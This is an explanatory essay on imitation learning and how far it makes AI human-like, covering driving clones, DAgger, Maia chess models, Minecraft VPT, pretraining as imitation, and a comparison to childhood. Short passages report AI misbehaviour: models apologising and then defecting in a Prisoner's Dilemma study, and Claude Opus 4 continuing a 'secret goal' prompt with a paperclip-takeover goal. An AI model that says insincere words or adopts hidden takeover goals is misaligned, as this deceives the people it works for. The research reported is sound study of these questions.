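# Imitation learning from human behaviour: how far it makes AI human-like, and how it differs from childhood

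## What imitation learning is, and what "human-like" can mean

Imitation learning trains a machine to do what a person did, using records that pair each situation the person faced with the action they took. The person is called the demonstrator. To make a car steer itself, for example, an engineer can log hours of camera images together with the angle at which a human driver held the wheel. The engineer then trains a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers) to produce that angle from that image. Nobody has to write rules for driving or define good driving. This simplest version of imitation learning is called behavioural cloning.

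Imitation learning produces a policy, a rule that maps each situation to a probability for every possible action. At an amber light, a driving policy might give 0.7 to braking and 0.3 to carrying on. If the drivers in the records braked seven times in ten, the policy imitates them correctly, whether or not the others should have carried on. Imitation copies habits and mistakes along with skill, which is a large part of why people expect it to produce something human-like.

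Written text supplies far more demonstrations than any fleet of cars. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "strawberry" may reach the model as "str", "aw" and "berry". In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of human text. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) puts the amount of text at about 10 trillion words for large models such as Meta's Llama. Predicting text well requires other skills. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a long post from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a page that begins a worked solution to 347 × 28. A model can predict the rest of that page reliably only if it has learned long multiplication.

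A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It continues whatever text it receives. After a question, it may write an answer or three more questions, because human documents contain both. Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. For example, developers might show the model dialogues between a user and a helpful assistant, then adjust it to make accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

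Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when reward follows them. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem a hundred times and twelve attempts reach the right answer. Training then makes the steps that led to those twelve answers more likely. This can work even if no human has ever solved the problem.

Pretraining also counts as imitation learning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrator, in a slightly loose sense, is whoever wrote the page. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, described the data to Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* as "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". He objects that such data contain no definition of the right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that earns reward, so a system can check what it has learned against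 what happens.

### Three senses of "human-like"

Calling one of these systems human-like can mean that it produces the same outputs as people in familiar situations. Alan Turing's imitation game tests this likeness of output, since the judge sees only typed answers. A stronger claim is that the system has the same dispositions as people, meaning stable tendencies to act in certain ways across situations, including situations that nobody demonstrated. The strongest claim is likeness of process, which means that the system produces its behaviour through the same sort of internal process as a person does.

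It is easy to infer one of these from another because they usually occur together in people. For example, a person who sincerely apologises usually also acts differently afterwards, and does both because they recognise that they did wrong. A language model learns from text containing many apologies, so it can easily learn at least the words.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models questions and answered each reply with a scripted challenge, ranging from mild doubt to "That's completely false". Of the 32,340 responses to these challenges, 33% contained an explicit apology. The models kept their original claim in 59% of the responses with an apology and 68% of those without, so an apology was only a weak sign that a model had changed its position. Apologies were more closely related to the strength of the challenge,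 appearing in 22.5% of responses to mild challenges and 42.4% of responses to strong ones. On the factual questions, about 96% of the first answers were correct, so few of them called for an apology.

A language model did the labelling. It agreed with a human annotator almost perfectly on what counts as an apology, but only 71% of the time on what had happened to the claim. People placate angry questioners too, but Alnasser and colleagues did not put the same complaints to humans, so the figures don't show how human the pattern is. They do show that the words of an apology alone are poor evidence of anything else.

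A system's behaviour after an apology is a better guide to its dispositions than the apology itself. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher by defecting, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. The study gave two copies of the same model a description of a supposedly finished round. Each copy decided whether to send an apology of at most 30 words, saw the other's decision, and then chose its next move.

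When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were described as having defected against a partner who had cooperated, they apologised almost every time and then cooperated in about 96% and 99% of cases respectively. Mistral Large 3 often apologised and then defected. In 30 games where one copy had cooperated, the other had defected and neither had any earlier history, both copies apologised and then defected every time. After a round in which both sides had defected, Mistral cooperated in about 49% of the trials in which it apologised and 94% of those in which it did not. The models chose when to apologise, so these figures don't show that apologising caused anything. But they do show that a model can apologise in human words without the disposition to make amends that normally goes with an apology.

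Even when a model follows through on an apology, its behaviour doesn't show what process produced it. GPT-5.5 might cooperate after an apology because it represents the earlier defection as a wrong to put right, or because cooperation tends to follow an apology in text. Its moves would look the same either way, so Ufeoshi and colleagues decline to call any of the models sincere or insincere.

An odd transcript occasionally hints at how a model produced its text. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model confirmed the sum in the working it writes out before its reply. It then began the reply with "No", reversed itself in the next line and apologised for the confusion. A person might write any of these sentences, but would not deny a sum they had just checked. Marks and colleagues attribute the slip to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes/no questions about simple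 arithmetic, though they still believe the network was attempting to portray a human-like character and doing it badly. They may be right, but the model still arrived at this apology differently from how a person would.

Much of the dispute about what AI assistants are is about which of these likenesses will hold. Marks and colleagues describe three views: assistants are "shallow, rigid systems" that match inputs to their training data, "alien creatures" whose learned goals and patterns of thought are inscrutable, or "something like a digital human". People who hold the first view can accept that all the outputs are human-like and still expect the likeness to break down in new situations. Those who hold the second expect stable dispositions that differ from ours. The third view implies human dispositions and perhaps something of the human process as well. Marks and colleagues favour a version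 of the third, in which the assistant is a character that the network learned to simulate from human text. They admit that it looks the least intuitive of the three, because the networks and their training have so little in common with brains and human learning.

### The machine as a child

One argument that imitation could make a machine human-like in more than its outputs is based on childhood. Infants become people in the company of other people, partly by imitating them, so a machine that imitates people might develop similarly.

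Turing (1950) compared teaching a machine to educating a child in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that contains the imitation game. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that at that rate sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a machine that played the game well, so he wanted a faster method. He saw an adult mind as the product of its initial state, its education and its other experience, and proposed building only the initial state, a "child programme", and educating it. He hoped that a child's brain would turn out to have "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make it easy to program. The builder would try one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again, much as evolution does but with an intelligent experimenter in place of natural selection.

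Turing's account of teaching starts with reward and punishment. A reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes them less likely, which is very nearly the modern definition of reinforcement learning. He thought this could be only part of teaching. If the teacher has no other channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who could discover the text of a poem only by guessing would receive a blow for every wrong guess. He concluded that teaching also needs "unemotional" channels, above all a language in which the teacher can give orders. He didn't think the machine would be entirely like a child, since it would have no legs and perhaps no eyes. But the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, persuaded him that teaching can succeed wherever teacher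 and pupil can communicate in both directions.

A language model learns mostly from a vast record of what adults have written, which plays no part in Turing's plan. Drechsler and Plump (2026) note in *Formal Raising* that developers first give a model broad capabilities and only later train its conduct, which departs from Turing's picture of education. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, want to change this order. They propose bringing up a model "much like a child", on text that runs from simple to complex, takes the form of one learner's experience and conveys values from the first token, but they report no results. By their account, existing models are not brought up this way, since pretraining shuffles texts at random, has no single point of view and includes social life only as something to observe.

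The developmental analogy is a bolder claim about training as it already is. It holds that training an AI on human data resembles raising a child closely enough for lessons from one to apply to the other. The best case for it is roughly as follows. A child starts with inherited structure but no culture, much as a network starts with an architecture but no knowledge. The child takes in the language and manners of the people around it long before it can judge them, and pretraining does the same for the network. Parents and teachers then encourage some conduct and discourage the rest, as developers do in post-training. Later, both child and network learn from the results of their own actions. The child develops human dispositions through this process, in addition to learning human phrases. If the network's training is similar enough, its dispositions should be human too, and developers can learn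 from how parents raise children.

Marks and colleagues point out that a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. They report that models also generalise differently from the same behaviour when its context changes.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and claims "striking parallels" between the learning trajectories of a language model and a child. Part of its evidence is weak. In the studies it cites, researchers prompted models to speak as children of various ages, and the language grew more complex with the simulated age. This shows how well a trained model can imitate a child of a given age, but it is not evidence of how the model developed. A comparison of networks at successive stages of training is more relevant. Their internal representations came to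 resemble first those of a child's brain and later those of an adult's. Yet *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) cautions that such matches are correlations and do not by themselves show that networks and children develop through the same mechanism. To show that, researchers would have to alter the training data, its order or the architecture and see whether development changes as the theory predicts.

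The analogy stands or falls on whether the two courses are alike in the respects that shape dispositions. Four of them matter most:

1. The starting state. It is not even obvious what the machine's birth is. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) likens the structure that nature gives a child to the bias that a model gets from its architecture and from pretraining. On that reading, trillions of words of human text stand in for evolution, and childhood begins only with post-training.

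2. The data. A language model learns from a quantity of text that no child could hear or read in a lifetime, while a child has a body, a household and other people who respond.

3. The motive for copying. A network in pretraining reproduces human text because its training adjusts it to do exactly that. Children may copy for reasons of their own, and some researchers doubt that copying is central to childhood at all. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) takes up Turing's proposal but treats children as builders of theories about how and why the world changes, and Sutton denies outright that they learn by imitation.

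4. Later learning from consequences. Children find out what their actions lead to, and so, in its way, does a model under reinforcement learning. But the model's reward is whatever its developers chose to score, and a policy that began as a copy of people may keep its human habits or lose them as training pushes it towards a higher score.

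## Learning to act from recordings of human actions

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University taught a van to follow a road. His system, ALVINN, was a small neural network that took in a camera image and output a steering direction. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1988) trained the first version on simulated pictures of roads, not on recordings of a human driver. The pictures took hours to generate, and the network went wrong when a real road curved more sharply than the simulated ones.

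In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a van using examples from a human driver. The person drove at about 4 miles per hour while the computer paired each camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, with the direction the person was steering. After about five minutes, the network could steer along the same road by itself. It could also handle stretches it had never seen, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

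Behavioural cloning still works in much the same way. Call each recorded situation s, and the action that the demonstrator took in it a. To train a policy on these pairs, engineers need a loss, meaning a score for how badly the policy predicted the recorded actions. The usual choice is the negative log-likelihood:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here N is the number of records, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy π gives to the recorded action aᵢ in the situation sᵢ. The loss is minus the average log probability of the demonstrator's actions. A record adds nothing to the loss if the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 1, and the amount it adds grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

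In the amber light example, seven drivers in ten brake. A policy that gives braking a probability of 0.7 has a loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.36 for each driver who braked and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 for each who carried on, which averages 0.61. A policy that gives braking 0.5 averages 0.69, and one that gives it 0.9 averages 0.76 because its loss is much larger for the three who carried on. The loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities equal the drivers' frequencies, so a perfectly trained clone would carry on through the light as often as the drivers did.

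Training adjusts the network's numbers slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of records. The engineers then put the trained policy in control. It receives the current situation, and the software either picks the most probable action or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The action changes the world, the policy receives the new situation, and the cycle repeats. The loss only compares the policy with the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator reached, so it doesn't measure whether the car stays on the road.

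### Compounding error

Once the policy is in control, its own actions affect which situations it meets. A small error can lead to a situation that the recordings don't cover, where the policy is more likely to err again. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use.

Pomerleau anticipated that recordings of a competent driver, who keeps to the middle of the road, would never show how to get back from the edge. He used software to create the missing examples. It shifted each image sideways by various amounts, seven times to the left and seven times to the right, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to match. ALVINN therefore learned to recover from calculated examples, not from a driver's demonstrations.

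He also worried that a network trained for a while only on long straight roads would lose what it had learned about bends and always steer straight ahead. So he kept a store of 200 road scenes for training, and made room for new ones mainly by discarding those for which the network already predicted the steering best.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total penalty from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. If the clone errs at rate ε in the demonstrator's situations, and each of the task's T steps carries a penalty of at most one point, then the clone's expected total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT².

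For a clone that errs on average once in a thousand steps, on a task of 100 steps, this gives 0.001 × 100² = 10 extra mistakes. The total can be this high because ε is an average over the steps, and all of the error may fall on the first one. The clone then has a 10% chance of going wrong at the start. If a wrong start leads to situations the demonstrator never encountered, the clone may get all 100 steps wrong, so the expected number of mistakes is 10% of 100, or 10. If the errors are spread evenly instead, and the clone never recovers from its first, the expected number is about 4.9, still far more than the 0.1 expected if mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes.

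One remedy is to ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations the learner gets into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a procedure for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Engineers first train a policy by ordinary cloning. The policy then performs the task, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken. The engineers add these labelled situations to the earlier records, train a new policy on the whole collection and repeat.

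For DAgger, the extra cost is at most uεT plus a term that does not grow with T, where u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If u = 1 and the constant term is ignored, the example gives 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 extra mistakes instead of 10. The improvement is smaller when wrong actions are harder to recover from. It disappears if one wrong action ruins everything that follows, as when a car goes over a cliff, because u can then be as large as T. DAgger's ε also differs from the earlier one because it is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, which may be harder to handle.

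Ross and colleagues tested this with a human's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that a badly steered kart falls off. Training the ordinary clone on more laps of human driving did not reduce its falls, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart never fell off.

They found the same thing in Super Mario Bros., although the demonstrator there was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone would end up right against one, a position absent from the records of the planner's play, and stay stuck. With DAgger, Mario eventually learned to get unstuck, because the method added those positions to the records.

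To train a car with DAgger, a driver would have to say, thousands of times, how they would steer while the learner was steering badly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that this is often impractical or impossible, and that learning from fixed recordings remains the dominant practice. They also found that this practice is better justified than earlier theory had suggested.

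The εT² ceiling still holds for any given ε. An engineer, however, wants to know how many recordings it takes to make a clone good, and the standard estimate turned out to be too pessimistic. Foster and colleagues looked at the chance that a clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a whole run. They showed that training with the negative log-likelihood shrinks this chance in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs, and that the length of the runs need not matter. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone falls short of the demonstrator by no more than

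8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the most reward that a run can earn and |Π| is the number of different policies that the network could represent. If every step can earn up to one point, R equals the length of the run. The shortfall then grows in proportion to the length and not to its square, and no method that consults the demonstrator, DAgger included, can improve on this in general.

The result holds only if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, the network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, and the same network is used at every step, as it is in nearly all real systems. People, like the drivers at the amber light, do not meet the first condition. Foster and colleagues prove that when demonstrators vary their actions, the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of the length, and that corrections from the demonstrator do not generally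 fix this.

Their experiments met the second condition by design, because the demonstrators were neural networks and each clone shared its demonstrator's architecture. Longer runs did not make the clone worse in a walking simulation or an Atari game. They did make it worse in a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex demonstrator. A human driver is presumably even more complex, and nobody can give the clone the driver's architecture. Foster and colleagues still expect corrections to help in practice, for reasons that existing theory is too coarse to capture.

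### Misleading clues and mixed demonstrators

A clone can also predict the demonstrator well for the wrong reason. Suppose a car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the camera can see it. Braking lasts for many frames, so in the recordings the light being on strongly predicts that the driver will keep braking. The network can greatly reduce its loss by learning to brake when the light is on. When the network drives the car, it approaches a pedestrian with the light off, so it doesn't brake and the light stays off.

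The policy has learned a correlate of braking instead of its cause, which researchers call causal confusion. Testing the clone on more recordings of the same driver would not reveal the fault, because the lamp predicts braking just as reliably there. Covering the dashboard would help, even though it gives the network less information. DAgger would also help, because the demonstrator would label the scene with the pedestrian and the unlit lamp as one that requires braking.

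Pomerleau examined his trained networks and found that they had learned to detect painted lines on multi-lane roads and the edges of the road on single-lane ones. Both are sensible things to steer by, but training selected them only because they correlated with the driver's steering. It would also have selected a lamp that correlated with the steering.

Another failure comes from pooling recordings of people who act differently. For example, if a tree lies in the middle of a road, half of the recorded drivers might pass it on the left and half on the right. A network that outputs a single steering angle and is trained to minimise squared error will learn the average of the two angles and drive straight into the tree, which none of the drivers did.

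A policy that gives a probability to each of many directions can put half on the left and half on the right, which is one reason for using such policies. But if the software draws a new direction for every frame, the car may start to go left and then switch to the right, until it is far enough to one side that its position determines the direction. This can happen even if each driver was consistent, because the network copies a mixture of drivers. One solution is to tell the network which sort of person to copy, an approach researchers have taken furthest in chess.

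### Chess players, mistakes included

Chess programs have played better than any human for about twenty years, so a program that plays like a human has to be made on purpose. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained a program called Maia to play like a human, using games from Lichess, a free chess website that keeps records of more than a billion games. Each Lichess player has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses, and the average at the time was 1525.

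Maia was a set of nine networks, one for each band of 100 rating points between 1100 and 1900. Its design came from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, but Maia learned to predict the moves in human games. AlphaZero searched many possible continuations before it moved, while Maia predicted a move without search, directly from the position and the moves that led to it.

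McIlroy-Young and colleagues measured how often a program chose the move the human had played. Each rating band had its own test set of about 500,000 positions. They left out the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared Maia with two engines built to win, Stockfish and Leela (an open-source version of AlphaZero). Chess sites usually weaken such engines so that people can beat them, for example by limiting how many moves ahead they search. The researchers tested 15 weakened versions of Stockfish, and all of them predicted the moves of strong players better than those of weak players. The stronger versions were also better than the weaker ones at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including beginners. A weakened Stockfish makes different mistakes from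 the ones people make.

The chess engine Leela, weakened by stopping its training early, matched human moves more often than Stockfish did, but its accuracy was about the same at every player rating. Maia matched human moves much more often than either. Each of Maia's nine networks was most accurate for players near the rating it had trained on, and less accurate for players rated higher or lower. A network that predicts 1100-rated players better than the networks trained on stronger players do must have learned something about the mistakes 1100-rated players make.

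*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as part of its input. It gave higher probabilities than the first Maia to the moves people played, and its advantage was larger for errors and blunders than for the best moves. All the models still predicted bad moves less well than good ones. Players try to find good moves, so they tend to agree on them, but they go wrong in many different ways.

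*Playing Dumb* (2026) uses this design to study how one network can play at 11 rating levels, from below 1100 to at least 2000. The researchers keep the position and the network's weights fixed and change only the rating label. The same network therefore predicts both a strong player's move and a beginner's, so its play under any one label doesn't show everything it can do.

How a clone chooses its move affects how human its mistakes are. Suppose that in some position 40% of beginners find the right reply and 10% make each of six different blunders. A clone that always plays the most probable move will never go wrong there, although most beginners do. To blunder as often as they do, it would have to pick its moves at random, in proportion to their probabilities.

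The current version, Maia-3, comes from *Chessformer* (2026). It was trained on fast Lichess games from January 2023 to July 2025, resampled so that every skill level counts equally. *Matilda* (2026), which presents a system built on Maia-3, describes Maia-3 as the most accurate current predictor of human moves.

All of these versions copy the typical player of a given strength. Copying one particular person is harder. *Matilda* reports that training the original Maia further on a single player's games raised the share of its moves that matched the player's by 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games by that player. With about 1,000 games, Maia without this training often did better. Maia4All, a 2026 method, starts from the profiles of similar players and needs only about 20 games.

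*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that training Maia-2 further on particular players raised the average move match by just 0.5%. The paper presents this as a sign that move accuracy is a poor measure of an individual's style.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about calling Maia human-like. First, the test scores one move at a time, always in a position that people had reached, so it doesn't measure the compounding error that would appear when Maia plays a whole game and has to continue from its own earlier moves. Second, people think ahead in chess, even if only by a few moves, whereas Maia runs no search. There is good reason to call Maia's moves human-like, including many of its errors, but this is little evidence of whether it chooses them the way a person does.

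### Video without the actions

Unlike chess notation, most recordings of human activity don't record every action exactly. A video of someone playing a computer game shows a tree falling, but not which keys the player held down or how they moved the mouse. The video therefore contains the situations but not the actions that behavioural cloning needs to learn to predict.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) dealt with this at OpenAI by training a second network to fill in the actions. They used Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. The company paid people to play normally while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements, and collected 1,962 hours of recordings. The second network, called an inverse dynamics model, learned from these recordings to infer the player's actions at each moment.

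Working out which keys a player pressed is much easier than cloning the player, because the network can use later frames. If a menu opens in the next frame, the player must have pressed the key that opens menus. A clone has to predict the key press beforehand, which requires some idea of what the player wants. The inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a clone to do equally well. It got 90.6% of key presses right on recordings it had not trained on, and later tests suggested that about 100 hours of labelled play would have been enough.

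Baker and colleagues then gathered around 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web and kept about 70,000 after filtering out material such as other game modes and videos with the player's face in the corner. The inverse dynamics model labelled these videos with inferred key presses and mouse movements. A new network then learned, by ordinary behavioural cloning, to predict each action using only the frames up to that moment. It acted 20 times a second through the same keyboard and mouse controls as a human player.

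The result was recognisably a Minecraft player. It chopped down trees, made planks, swam, hunted animals, raided village chests and built pillars under its own feet to climb. But it was not very good, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. A crafting table takes a proficient person about 50 seconds, or 970 actions in a row, so errors can easily compound. The clone also had no particular goal, because it had learned to do whatever a person in the videos might do next, and people in the videos do all sorts of things.

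The clone improved with further training on narrower data. Baker and colleagues asked paid players to build a basic house in ten minutes, then trained the clone on the recordings. It began to make wooden tools and even stone ones, which the first version never did.

A lower loss did not reliably mean better play. After seven passes through the web videos, the clone began to get worse at predicting the paid players' actions, but its play did not get worse. Baker and colleagues suggest that the paid players may have played differently from the people in the web videos, or that their recordings may have looked different.

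The need for recorded actions also limits what developers can clone elsewhere. Driving is well suited to cloning because a car can log its steering wheel and pedals alongside the camera images. Robot arms are harder because videos of people cooking contain no motor commands, so somebody usually has to guide the robot through the task to record them. Screen recordings of computer use, like Minecraft videos, lack the mouse and keyboard actions. Baker and colleagues had computer use in mind when they chose to work through a mouse and keyboard. They point to jobs such as booking flights and navigating websites, which lack large sets of labelled recordings and are very hard to learn by reinforcement learning alone.

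### Adding reward to a clone

Reinforcement learning alone is hard in such settings because reward can only strengthen behaviour that occurs at least once. In Minecraft, a player already facing a tree needs 60 attack actions in a row to gather one log. A policy that chose at random whether to attack at each step, with even odds, would succeed with a probability of (1/2)⁶⁰, about one in a billion billion. When Baker and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a random network, it earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

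Starting from the clone worked better, since it already chopped trees. Baker and colleagues set it the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world, which usually takes a proficient player more than twenty. They rewarded it for each item along the way. After about 1.3 million attempts, the clone trained on web videos had learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but it never smelted the iron, probably because it was so unlikely to do so before the reward training, even with the materials in hand.

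A second version, which began from a clone trained further on videos of people starting new games, did make the diamond pickaxe, but in only 2.5% of attempts, compared with 12% for human players with the same goal. It did better than the players on the two earlier items, making an iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts, compared with their 57%, and finding diamonds in almost 20%, compared with their 15%.

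Cloning gave the policy a range of human behaviours, and further training reinforced those that led to reward. In Minecraft, however, training on reward for the early items can erase skills that are needed later. Baker and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grew as the policy's action probabilities moved away from those of the original clone. When they left this penalty out, progress stopped after about 100,000 attempts. The policy could collect logs and make planks, sticks and crafting tables, but it had probably lost later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, before it could be rewarded for them.

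## Learning to write by predicting human text

Pretraining is behavioural cloning with writers as the demonstrators. It uses the same loss as the cloned driver, the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the tokens of a text. For language models, researchers usually call this loss cross-entropy. Take one point in a text, and let p(x) be the share of texts with this beginning that continue with the token x. Let q(x) be the probability that the model gives to x. The expected loss at that point is

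H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first term, the entropy H(p), depends only on how much the writers differ from each other, so training can't reduce it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q), measures how far the prediction is from the writers' frequencies. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

Suppose that 70% of the people who write about a disputed question answer A and 30% answer B. These are the same proportions as for the drivers at the amber light, so the best predictor gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, whether or not A is true. Its loss of 0.61 is all entropy, and any other prediction adds divergence.

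To turn predictions into writing, software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If a user asks the model the disputed question in two separate conversations, it answers A and then B with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and B and then A with the same probability, so it contradicts itself 42% of the time. This happens because the model copies a mixture of writers rather than a single consistent one, much as the car copied a mixture of drivers at the fallen tree.

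The software could instead pick the most probable token every time. The model would then always answer A, and its output would no longer reflect the 30% who answer B, even though the network still gives B a probability of 0.3. A common compromise is nucleus sampling, which rules out the least likely tokens but still draws at random from the rest. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) compares this to throwing a die with fewer faces.

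Each token the model writes becomes part of the text it must continue, just as a car's drift towards the edge of the road changes the situation its driver faces next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, an older model, in which the narrator says they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls that she always used to make it for them.

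### How context narrows the mixture

A model rarely has to predict what writers in general would put next, because the text so far usually contains clues about who is writing and where. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes this with a hidden context for each document. If the context is friends in a bar, for example, words such as "beer" and "wine" become more likely. With k standing for a kind of writer, the best prediction is

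P(next token | text so far) = Σₖ P(k | text so far) × P(next token | k, text so far)

Suppose 60% of the writers who answer B use a certain phrase earlier in their text, but only 5% of those who answer A do. Before the phrase appears, the model should give B a probability of 0.3. Afterwards it should give B 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.035), or about 0.84. Two conversations that both contain the phrase would contradict each other only 27% of the time. With enough clues, the model would write almost as consistently as one person.

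Andreas tested this on a made-up encyclopedia. One type of author asserted statements from one list, a second type from another list, and a third from both, even where the lists conflicted. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each by a single author, without labelling the authors. When the network wrote its own articles, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second and 36% only with the third. Most of the articles were therefore internally consistent, although different articles contradicted each other.

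A simple linear model could also identify the type of author from the network's internal state, with 98% accuracy at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of its output was of that type.

Real models respond to the same sort of clue. TruthfulQA is a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. Andreas reports that a model answered about 38% of them truthfully after an ordinary prompt, 58% after a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and less than 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained the answers, so the model must have been capable of some true answers that it didn't give after the ordinary prompt.

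Sometimes the model's clue about the writer comes from its own output. If it happens to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are" with "sentient", the most plausible next words are those of someone who believes that. A person would normally have held the belief before starting the sentence, but the model can arrive at it by sampling one unlikely word.

### Whose behaviour the text records

The loss is calculated over tokens, so people who write more have more influence on the model, and people who write nothing have none. Suppose that 70% of people would answer A to a question and 30% would answer B, but those who answer B write about it ten times as often. The best predictor then gives B a probability of 300/370, or 0.81, although most people would answer A.

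Models trained only on text from a past period make it easier to see whose outlook a model reproduces. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Harvard Library's collection of digitised books supplied 97.7% of the tokens, and British Library books 1.7%. The proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, which record how witnesses and defendants spoke, supplied 0.07%. TypewriterLM therefore mainly imitates the small part of the population who published books that libraries kept.

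Luo and colleagues then measured how well various models predicted short descriptions of 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. The models trained on historical text did worse on events after their cutoff date, while the modern Llama-3.1-8B did about equally well across the whole period. TypewriterLM has the same basic architecture as Llama and is nearly as large, so the difference most likely comes from its training text.

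The period a model's training text comes from also affects what it writes. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a model trained on text from before 1931. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) quotes its advice that a gentleman may call on a lady no more than once a fortnight in winter and once a month in summer. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model called a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

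Later text and modern habits can still influence these models. Luo and colleagues note that talkie can name the American president of 1936, so its training data must have included some later text. They also warn that the usual methods of turning such a model into an assistant bring back modern language and habits, so they wrote TypewriterLM's example answers using only words from its historical sources, apart from a short list of function words such as "the".

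Researchers have also built period models in other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a classical Chinese model whose training text stops at 1840. Andreas points out that English dominates the training data of the most capable modern models. He expects these models to represent a writer's beliefs and aims less well, or not at all, in languages with less text.

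### What the text leaves out

Even a complete collection of everything people wrote would leave out most of what they did. A recipe may include the instruction to fold in the eggs, but not the movements of the cook's hand or the batch that failed. Published prose is also more careful than ordinary thought, because writers revise it. A finished proof, for example, gives a model trained on it few of the failed attempts that came before.

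Motives are often missing from the text as well. In a story that Marks and colleagues use as an example, David writes Linda a lukewarm reference because he secretly wants the job she has applied for. The story includes this motive, which the reference would never mention. Fiction is one of the few places where a model can read what a character did, said and privately wanted side by side. But novelists choose these motives to make a good story, and real people may have different ones.

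Fiction also gives models examples of behaviour that nobody has ever carried out. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and let the model continue. The model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that any training after pretraining encouraged this goal, and think the model was drawing on AI characters in its pretraining text.

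Some researchers think text omits something more basic. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) discusses a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns the patterns in two people's messages. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't learn what the messages mean because it never sees the world they describe. The paper proves the weaker claim that systems learning from language without its context form poorer representations of intended meaning. It also notes that the most capable models no longer learn from text alone.

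### Predicting people without resembling them

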